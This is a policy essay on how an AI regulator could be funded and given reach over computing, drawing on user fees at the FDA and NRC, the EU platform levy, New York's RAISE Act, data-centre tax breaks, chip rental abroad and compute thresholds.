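When an industry shrinks, an earmarked tax raises less money, but a user fee can still cover the regulator's budget. Suppose a regulator needs $100 million a year and the industry sells $50 billion of chips, so a 0.2% tax covers the budget. If sales halve, the tax raises only $50 million. A user fee would still collect $100 million, but each company would pay twice as much relative to its sales and would probably complain to the legislature.

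Earmarking doesn't guarantee that an agency receives the money. New York charges phone customers a monthly fee connected with emergency calls, and the Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly listed the state among those that spend such fees on other things. A legislature can also respect the earmark but cut the agency's ordinary budget by the same amount, leaving the agency no better off.

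When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis, it went unusually far to protect the bureau's funding. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for it every year. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, and in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Special funding can make an agency's budget harder to cut, but a majority in Congress can still cut it by changing the law.

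### Faster drug reviews

The best-studied fees are those that drug companies pay to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new medicine, and patients and manufacturers complained. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge for reviews. Congress required it to spend the fees on reviewing drugs, and allowed it to collect them only if spending from general revenue didn't fall below a set level. The FDA in turn promised the industry that it would meet deadlines. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, a period it later shortened to ten.

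The fee for a full drug application to the FDA rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Industry fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human medicines.

GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drug applications had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that reviews sped up as the FDA gained staff, whether fees or general revenue paid the salaries. The fees helped because they paid for more reviewers, and an appropriation of the same size would probably have helped too.

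*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, for example, 5.5 times the odds would mean that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were too.

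Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff wrote to the journal to dispute the data. Carpenter and his co-authors made corrections but stood by their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems. They suggested that the deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

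The overall record is less alarming. GAO found that 6 of the 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were withdrawn for safety reasons (3.1%), compared with 9 of the 259 approved in the eight years after (3.5%). The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to medicines had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. The fees probably did more good than harm, even if some rushed decisions were bad.

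The harm Carpenter describes came from the deadlines, and a legislature could charge a fee without setting any. But the drug companies supported the fee because it came with deadlines. AI companies release new models every few months, so they would probably ask for decisions within weeks in return for paying.

The fees also shaped which skills the FDA acquired. Until 2002 it couldn't spend them on monitoring medicines after approval, so they paid for the faster reviews that companies wanted. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. An AI regulator that could spend its fees only on checks before a model's release might lack staff to investigate when customers found a dangerous use for the model.

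### Reactors and cigarettes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had to recover most or nearly all of its budget from fees since 1990. It charges companies for work on their own applications and inspections, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. Annual fees, which are more than $5 million for each operating power reactor, cover most of its other costs. Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend.

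The NRC's workforce has grown and shrunk with the industry's prospects. In the 2000s power companies planned a wave of new reactors, and the commission grew to nearly 4,000 staff by about 2010 to review them. Most of the projects collapsed, and the staff later fell below 3,000. Old reactors also closed, leaving fewer to share the fixed costs. If those costs are $500 million, the fee per reactor is $4.8 million with 104 reactors and $5.3 million with 94. Congress has since capped the annual fee for reactors.

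Hourly charges are hardest on companies that haven't sold anything yet. A developer with a new reactor design pays for every question the NRC's engineers investigate, years before it earns any revenue. Congress more than halved the hourly rate for many of these applicants, starting in October 2025. A similar charge for testing AI models would be trivial for Google but might keep out a start-up.

The NRC has sometimes put a company's finances ahead of safety. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Regulators can become protective of an industry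 without depending on it for money, and the NRC's fees are an unlikely explanation here because a few weeks' shutdown would hardly have changed what the owner owed.

Faivre and Cen cite the US tobacco fee as a precedent. A 2009 law gave the FDA authority over tobacco products and made manufacturers and importers pay the whole cost of regulating them. The total fee rose from $85 million in 2009 to $712 million in 2019, a large budget for a new regulator. Congress fixed it at $712 million for every later year, with no adjustment for inflation, so it has since lost more than a fifth of its purchasing power. Congress also divided the fee among a fixed list of products that omits e-cigarettes, so e-cigarette makers pay nothing, although their products created much of the FDA's new work. By the court-ordered deadline of September 2020, they had applied for permission to sell over 6 million products,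 and the agency fell far behind.

In April 2025 the Trump administration removed the head of the tobacco center and eliminated some of its offices. Fees on tobacco companies funded the center, so the cuts saved taxpayers no money. Even when a fee guarantees an agency's income, the government can still dismiss its staff.

For AI, the list of products would go out of date even faster. If a law passed in 2022 had charged only for training runs, the regulator would have collected nothing for the computing that models now use to reason before they answer.

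### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union has charged technology companies for their own supervision since 2023. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission oversees online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and recovers the cost from them each year. The first year's charges came to about €45 million. The Commission divides the total mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit. A company with a profit of €40 billion therefore pays at most €20 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. The other companies cover any shortfall this cap creates.

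Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court over their bills. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the bills because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions on individual companies. The law required a delegated act, a type of rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court didn't rule against charging platforms for supervision, and it kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

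Losing the case apparently didn't deter the Commission. Six weeks later it announced preliminary findings that both companies had broken the act by making it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. Still, a fee on AI computing could face similar disputes, since the companies went to court over how to count users, and computing is harder to define. A law that charged by computing power would need to specify in advance how to convert different chips into a common unit, and who estimates the figure when a company keeps poor records.

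### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has passed a law that charges AI developers directly for their regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue, must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs before it may develop or operate the model in New York. The state can recover unpaid charges, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

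Under the charge, companies pay "pro rata shares" of "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act. The clause sets no amount and doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or the number of companies. In late November the state had opened its registration portal, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* told developers to prepare for the payments without giving a figure. The closest available figure comes from the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, whose *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for the act's computer systems and staff. If eight companies divided that equally, each would owe $1.3 million, which is 0.26% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and a negligible share for the largest.

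New York's charge, the first of its kind in America, depends on a measure of computing, but the state collects it without tracking any chips. Like the EU, New York relies on figures that developers report themselves. Cloud or chip records would therefore help it find companies that should have registered but didn't.

The charge may not pay for testing models, because it covers only the cost of administering the act, which mostly requires companies to publish and submit documents. New York has set up a separate research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. New York will therefore have a regulator with a reliable income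 and a group of expert scientists, but neither will have a right to examine an unreleased model.

The fee also depends on the act remaining in force. DWT expects that the federal government could challenge the act under President Trump's order against state AI laws. The draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI would also override state AI laws for three years, though it might spare some.

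### What takes longer than raising money

The new office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September 2026, more than three months before the act takes effect, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The appointee, Marc Gilman, had been general counsel and head of compliance at a compliance software company. WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that more staff were to follow within months and that employees of the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, were already working on the act.

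That department has built a specialist team before. In testimony published by the New York State Assembly, the official who led its oversight of virtual currency for four years from 2022 said she had tripled the number of staff and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. The department also began charging virtual currency companies for their supervision during that time. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the person who ran the programme, and the work required expertise in finance and law, which New York has in abundance. Few people anywhere know how to test whether an AI model could help design a pathogen or is hiding what it can do.

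Most of those people work for AI companies, which can pay several times a civil servant's salary. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Britain's institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what the leading companies offer. Some applicants will accept lower pay because they care about the work. A larger budget will attract few others unless the law exempts the agency from normal pay limits.

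The FDA had money, a willing industry and a large supply of university-trained doctors, chemists and statisticians to hire from, and it still gave itself five years to reach its review targets. An AI regulator that received $100 million tomorrow might sensibly spend much of it in the first years on outside testing groups and on training its own staff.

Staff who assess AI models' most dangerous abilities may also need security clearances, and in late 2024 the US government took about eight months to process a typical top-secret clearance. Secrecy can also keep results from people who could use them. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes an executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when the government may share its assessments of frontier models with developers and researchers. A state regulator without cleared staff would probably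 have even more trouble getting these assessments.

A fee doesn't give a regulator access to companies' models, which requires either legal authority or the companies' consent. The EU's AI Office can demand access despite its small budget, while Britain's better-funded institute needs developers to agree. New York may eventually combine money with stronger powers. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would give regulators more authority over how companies develop models and require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

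### When a few companies pay

An agency that depends on a handful of companies for funding may hesitate to upset them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks until 2011, was funded by fees from those banks. A Senate investigation found that the largest, Washington Mutual, supplied 12–15% of the office's revenue. The office's examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual over several years, but their superiors took little formal action before the bank collapsed in 2008. Banks could also change regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office from another federal regulator in 2007 and took its fees with it.

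The fees were probably one cause among several. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to ask Congress for its budget, also failed to see how fragile the investment banks it supervised had become. As with the Minerals Management Service, political enthusiasm for the industry would have weakened supervision under any funding system.

If eight developers shared New York's costs equally, each would supply 12.5% of the office's income, about the same share as Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. But the developers can't easily take their money elsewhere, because the RAISE Act applies to any covered model that operates in New York. To avoid the charge, a developer would have to give up its customers there. The companies' main leverage is lobbying over the law itself in Albany and Washington.

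The strongest evidence on how to limit this influence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator. Some plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

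The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the method of payment contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than testing an AI model, because two honest auditors could disagree about a model. Still, the experiment suggests that an industry can pay for honest checks if companies can't pick who does them. New York's proposal to license auditors would let the state remove careless ones, but if developers still chose among the rest, auditors would have a reason to be lenient.

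The American drug fee has a different weakness, which is that it expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Companies negotiate from a strong position because the agency would have to dismiss many of its reviewers if Congress let the fee lapse. A permanent fee avoids this if Congress adjusts it for inflation, which it failed to do for the tobacco fee. The requirement to keep up spending from general revenue is worth copying because it leaves the agency with some money that doesn't come from the industry.

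A levy on chips would make the regulator depend, at least in part, on companies other than the ones it oversees. Nvidia would pay the levy, while the regulator's hardest decisions would concern OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Amazon would both pay the levy and be regulated. But the regulator's income would rise and fall with chip sales, so its managers would gain from an AI boom and have reason to dislike any rule that slowed one. A government that owned shares in AI companies would have the same incentive.

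A legislature could weaken this link by fixing the agency's budget separately and saving any surplus. Suppose a levy raises $200 million in its first year, $300 million in its second and $100 million in its third. An agency that spent whatever came in would hire quickly, much as the NRC did for reactors that nobody built, and then have to cut its budget by two-thirds. With a fixed budget of $200 million, it could save $100 million in the second year and spend it in the third. A later legislature could still take the savings, as New York has done with its phone fees.

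## What happens when computing can be moved, rented or done with less hardware?

A government can tax or inspect only the computing it can reach. Companies can build their next data centre in another state or country, rent chips abroad, or divide one training run among several sites. As training methods improve, they can also get the same result from fewer chips. Each of these weakens a different kind of rule. Moving a data centre avoids a local electricity tax but not a threshold on the size of a training run. Better training methods weaken that threshold wherever the chips are, because companies can get the same result from a smaller run.

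### Do tax breaks decide where data centres go?

Most US states exempt servers and other data-centre equipment from sales tax. If companies choose sites mainly for these tax breaks, a state that taxed chips would lose the data centres and the chance to inspect them.

Official estimates of how much investment tax breaks attract vary widely. In 2019 Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's tax exemption would not have come without it. Georgia's evaluators borrowed that figure in 2022. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, repeated the Georgia study with state records on 34 data centres and a national database, and put the figure at 30%. They suggest that exemptions may lose their effect as more states offer them, and that an established cluster attracts new data centres by itself. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's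 *Data Surge* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that, for business incentives in general, companies would have made the same choice without them 75% to 98% of the time.

The choice of estimate decides whether Virginia's exemption makes or loses money. Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the exemption's cost at $3.23 billion for fiscal 2024 and 2025 together. It expects the investment from those years to bring in $5.35 billion of other state and local taxes over five years. Without the exemption, the state would collect both sums, but only on the investment that still came. If *b* is the share of investment that depends on the exemption, that makes

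(1 − *b*) × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion)

| Share that depends on the exemption | Net revenue with it ($ billion) | Revenue without it ($ billion) | Gain or loss from the exemption ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (JLARC) | 2.11 | 0.86 | +1.25 |
| 75% | 2.11 | 2.14 | −0.03 |
| 30% (Georgia's estimate) | 2.11 | 6.01 | −3.89 |

The exemption therefore pays for itself only if at least three-quarters of the investment came because of it. Georgia's 30% may not apply to Virginia, but it comes from much better data than Georgia's evaluators had when they used JLARC's figure.

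Georgia's tax exemption for data centres also aimed to draw them to rural counties, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025). A company in one of the smallest counties has to invest only $25 million to qualify, compared with $250 million in a large one. Most of the state's data centres are still in greater Atlanta.

National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that sales tax exemptions for data center equipment shouldn't be called subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment. That fits the economists' case against taxing goods used in production. But whatever the exemption is called, a company saves the same amount by choosing a state that offers it over one that doesn't.

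### What Virginia expected to lose, and what it lost

Virginia's officials badly underestimated the cost. The forecasts in the table come from *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) by The Commonwealth Institute, which wants data centres to pay more tax.

| Fiscal year | Cost of the exemption | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $2.1 million | Forecast when Virginia introduced it |
| 2020 | $133.4 million | Official estimate |
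| 2021 | $56.6 million | Forecast made in 2016 |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion | Reported by operators |
| 2025 | $1.9 billion | Reported by operators |

MultiState, which tracks state legislation, puts the first forecast at about $1.5 million a year, which was no closer to the actual figure. Other states have had similar surprises. Texas's projected loss rose from $157 million to over $1 billion in less than two years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax* (2025).

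The industry grew faster than expected, but Virginia also lacked information about how much companies were buying. The Virginia Department of Taxation (2021) said it had based its estimate for 2020 on the minimum investment that companies had promised, and warned that they might be buying more. In 2021 the legislature required every company claiming the exemption to report its investment, jobs, exempt purchases and tax savings annually. For fiscal 2025 the state received 62 reports, covering $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software.

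A tax break gave Virginia some of the records that a tax would have produced, because companies had to file to keep the break. Nobody independently checked the operators' figures, which cover the dollar value of equipment but not the number of chips or what customers use them for. A legislature could ask for that information too.

### Virginia's tax on electricity

In 2026 Virginia's Senate wanted to end the exemption from 2027, while the House of Delegates wanted to keep it and add clean-energy conditions. The dispute held up the state budget for months. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed repeal because she feared that breaking a promise due to last until 2035 would hurt Virginia's reputation with investors, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*. Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026)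 reported that legislators passed a compromise on 22 June that kept the exemption and taxed data centres' electricity instead.

The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years from July 2026. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. Revenue reaches that cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that, it can't grow with the industry as the cost of the exemption did. Even at the cap, the tax would recover less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025.

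Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the place with the lowest taxes, including abroad. Virginia's legislators were betting that the companies had fewer places to go. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that the industry had protected its tax breaks by threatening to leave, but other states had begun to consider restrictions too. In June, about two dozen of the 38 states with incentives were considering cutting them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). By September, more than ten had paused or cancelled exemptions, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in McGeever's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech With Tax* (2026). States can weaken tax competition without a treaty if enough of them cut their incentives at the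 same time.

It is too early to know whether Virginia's tax will drive anyone away. A data centre takes about two years to build, so most of those opening now were planned before the tax existed.

### Power, land and time

Companies in a hurry may care more about how soon they can switch the chips on than about taxes. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and estimated how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

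| Setback | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| Typical state tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Moderate tariff on servers | 172 |

They call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. On these figures, losing tax breaks costs nearly as much as a six-month delay, but the taxes considered for AI oversight are much smaller. If a data centre pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Virginia's tax raises its electricity price by about 14%. Even if the tax became permanent, the model implies a loss of about $60 million, the same as from a one-month delay. A 1% tax on chips would cost even less. A data centre of this size holds roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, the tax would be $25 million, about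 the same as the loss from a two-week delay.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* also suggests that the largest companies would not move far to avoid a small tax. In counties where companies such as Amazon and Google build data centres for their own use, state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment. The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright conclude that power, land and fibre-optic cables decide where these centres are built. In counties with colocation centres, where a landlord leases space to many tenants, incentives equal 62% of construction investment, so those landlords may be more willing to move. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though this finding does little to help them argue for tax breaks.

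Virginia may run short of electricity while companies still want to build there. The Cooper Center at the University of Virginia says the industry grew there partly because of cheap, reliable energy, as well as fibre, land, nearby customers and the tax break. According to News-Press NOW, JLARC now thinks it would be difficult to build enough infrastructure to meet even half of the unconstrained demand for power.

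Companies can move computing abroad, but that also takes time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate an average of 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, before any delays from the war in Iran. Most of the other countries they studied need two to three years. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth in their ranking of attractive locations, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Making companies wait a year for a chip inspection would therefore do far more damage than charging them for it.

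Governments can also use faster approval as a bargaining tool. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose offering it to projects that use clean energy or make tax commitments. A government could add chip records and access for inspectors to the conditions. If opening three months earlier is worth $178 million, a company would accept a lot of paperwork. But the office granting fast approvals could come to favour building as many data centres as possible, as the Minerals Management Service came to favour drilling, so a separate body should carry out the inspections.

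### Renting chips in another country

A company can use a chip in Malaysia from an office in Shanghai. Only data crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. US export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS has long held that selling computing time is not in itself an export. A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may therefore be able to rent one lawfully in a third country. In May 2025 BIS warned that cloud companies could need a licence if they knew that a customer based in China would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covers only a small part of the market.

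The usual proposal is to make cloud companies check who each customer is, who owns it and how it pays. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. The rule would have required them to verify foreign customers' identities, certify each year that their checks met its standard, and report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also have restricted accounts for particular customers or countries.

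The Commerce Department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of its two legal bases, in January 2025. The other is an order on cyberattacks that Trump signed at the end of his first term. It supports the identity checks but doesn't mention AI training.

The rule would not have applied to a Malaysian or Emirati cloud company that owned its Nvidia chips. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips, as it does for exports. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but BIS gains no new power unless it becomes law.

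Whether renting chips is worse than selling them depends on what a government fears. A rented chip stays in a building whose owner keeps records and can end the customer's access the same day, whereas a chip sold abroad may be impossible to recover. Renting therefore suits a government that wants information and the power to intervene. But cutting off a customer doesn't undo training that has already finished. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which the customer can download in a little over two hours over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second.

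Customer checks have an advantage over chip licensing for building regulatory capacity, because they cover who is using computing and for what. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing their customers use and whether they are training models or running them. Officials would learn more about AI developers from this data than from shipping documents. But BIS is already slow to process chip licences, and cloud companies have far more customers than chipmakers do. The new work would probably make the delays worse unless the law covered only very large rentals.

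### One training run, several buildings

Training normally requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is why companies put them in one place. Researchers have found ways for groups of chips to work separately for longer between exchanges. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication between eight groups of chips, though on small models.

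Leading companies already train AI models across multiple sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once. In November 2025, Microsoft described a dedicated network connecting its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites without a large increase in time or cost.

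Splitting a training run across several data centres hardly helps a company hide it, because each site would still draw hundreds of megawatts and one company would own or rent them all. But it does weaken rules that apply to single sites. Executive Order 14110 defined a reportable cluster as machines in a single data centre, which would miss a network of smaller centres. The EU counts all the operations used to train a model, wherever the company performs them. This requires records from several sites, and perhaps several countries, but the rule still applies as companies link more data centres.

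Groups of volunteers and small firms also train models together over the ordinary internet. One of the largest, Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that such projects were about a thousand times smaller than leading companies' training runs, but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leaders. The projects would catch up in about five years if both rates continued, but that probably won't happen, because finding more volunteers with expensive chips gets harder. For now, the most capable models are trained elsewhere, so a regulator wouldn't miss them by overlooking these projects.

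### The same ability from fewer chips

Better training methods are a more serious problem for chip records than distance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, combined the results of many tests and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly consistent with the earlier estimate.

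In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual algorithmic improvements on small models and found that these explained only a small part of the supposed gains. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as models get larger. A small developer may therefore benefit much less than average.

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known case of a capable model that used relatively little computing. The Chinese company released it in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's published figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, less than a tenth as many, and the company reported that V3 did better on most tests. Companies' own test results tend to favor their models, and one pair of models doesn't establish a trend. Still, V3 was well below the EU's threshold,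 which Meta's model exceeded by a wide margin.

To see how a fixed threshold loses coverage, suppose a worrying ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and the computing it requires halves every eight months. The third column shows how many H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, could do the training in 90 days. The last column shows the chance that 300 random checks on a register of a million chips would find at least one missing if a developer kept that many chips away from their registered addresses.

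| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed | Above the EU's threshold? | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | Yes | over 99% |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,400 | Yes | 97% |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | Yes | 70% |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | No | 34% |

The threshold stops covering the ability after about 27 months. This would take 17 months if the computing needed halves every 5 months, and almost four years if it halves every 14 months. Newer chips also do more work, so the number of chips needed would fall faster than the table shows.

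A legislature could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more and more harmless models. The EU's law has a better remedy, which lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. To use that power, the AI Office has to know what the model can do, and it can't learn that from a compute record.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make the best case for keeping thresholds anyway, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better methods also help the leading developers, who will usually discover a dangerous ability first because they have the most computing power. A regulator that watches the largest training runs would then see the ability before it spreads. In the example above, the regulator would have about two years to learn how to test for it and prepare defences, but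 would need staff capable of doing so.

Because computing can be moved, rented or done with less hardware, chip records are more useful as an early warning than as a permanent barrier. Even Barnett and Scher, who strongly support chip controls, list the viability of compute governance as an open research question.

### Which governments can use these tools?

A government's options depend on which part of the industry it can reach.

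| Tool | States that design or make chips | States that host data centres | States that only buy AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for new chips | Yes | Only for re-exports | No |
| Chip registry | Yes, starting at the factory or designer | Yes, for chips inside the country | Hardly anything to register |
| Electricity taxes and building permits | Only for data centres at home | Yes | No |
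| Cloud customer checks | Only if the cloud company is also theirs | Yes | Only for local resellers |
| Rules and taxes on AI services sold to residents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States can use every row, and few other countries can use nearly as many. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its share of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 at around 75%. South Korea makes most of the memory that AI chips need, but like Australia and Italy it has no publicly known major AI cluster. South Korea could help track new chips, but would have few at home to inspect. The Emirates host large clusters and can set conditions for the data centres, but the clusters run on American chips, which the United States can stop supplying.

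Most countries are in the last column. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Irwin and colleagues adopt the terms "Compute North" for countries that have the chips and "Compute South" for those that must rent them.

A country without chips can still regulate AI if companies want its customers. The EU hosts less than 5% of the world's AI computing, but developers accept the AI Act because they want to sell to about 450 million people. A small, poor country can't expect the same response, since a developer could stop serving it.

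### A tax collected where people use AI

Most chip and computing taxes would bring these countries nothing. If Kenya taxed data-centre electricity, a company could serve Kenyan customers from Finland. But a company owes a token tax on AI services to the country where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can avoid taxes on automation or corporate profits by running their models in low-tax countries, but can't avoid a token tax this way because their customers stay where they are.

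Many countries already collect value-added tax from foreign companies that sell films, games and software online. The seller registers with the tax authority, charges the tax and sends it in, without needing an office in the country. A token tax could use the same returns, and if it were charged as a percentage of the bill, a small tax authority wouldn't have to audit token counts. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies below a set revenue to spare small domestic ones.

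The main obstacle is political. The United States threatened tariffs when European countries introduced digital services taxes, which fell mostly on American companies. Canada dropped its own tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, as the EU did with its privacy law. Extending an ordinary value-added tax to AI services would be safer than a special tax, because local and foreign sellers would pay the same rate.

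A tax on AI services would raise little at first. Suppose a country has 10 million people, and 5% of them pay $240 a year for an AI service. A 1% tax on that $120 million would raise $1.2 million, enough to pay a handful of officials. They would also learn from the tax returns which companies sell AI in the country.

Small countries could do more with the money by pooling it. Ten countries of 10 million people each would raise a total of $12 million a year, slightly more than the US government gave CAISI in 2026, and could pay for a shared testing office. The office could test only models on public sale unless developers agreed to show it more. Developers would be more likely to agree for a combined market of 100 million people than for a single country's.

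## What does private ownership of computing do to public oversight?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing, so regulators depend on private owners for information about how developers use it. Private ownership can help a regulator, because large companies keep detailed records and many of their employees could expose a lie. But these companies can also afford to fight rules they dislike, and they employ most of the people who understand the technology.

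### Who owns the chips?

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, the equivalent of roughly 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. The table compares what companies owned around the end of 2025 with what their leading AI developers used, in millions of H100-equivalents.

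| Company | Owned | Used by its frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | almost 3.5 | not given |
| Amazon | 2.5 | not given |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | not given |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 |
| xAI | most of what it used | 0.6 |

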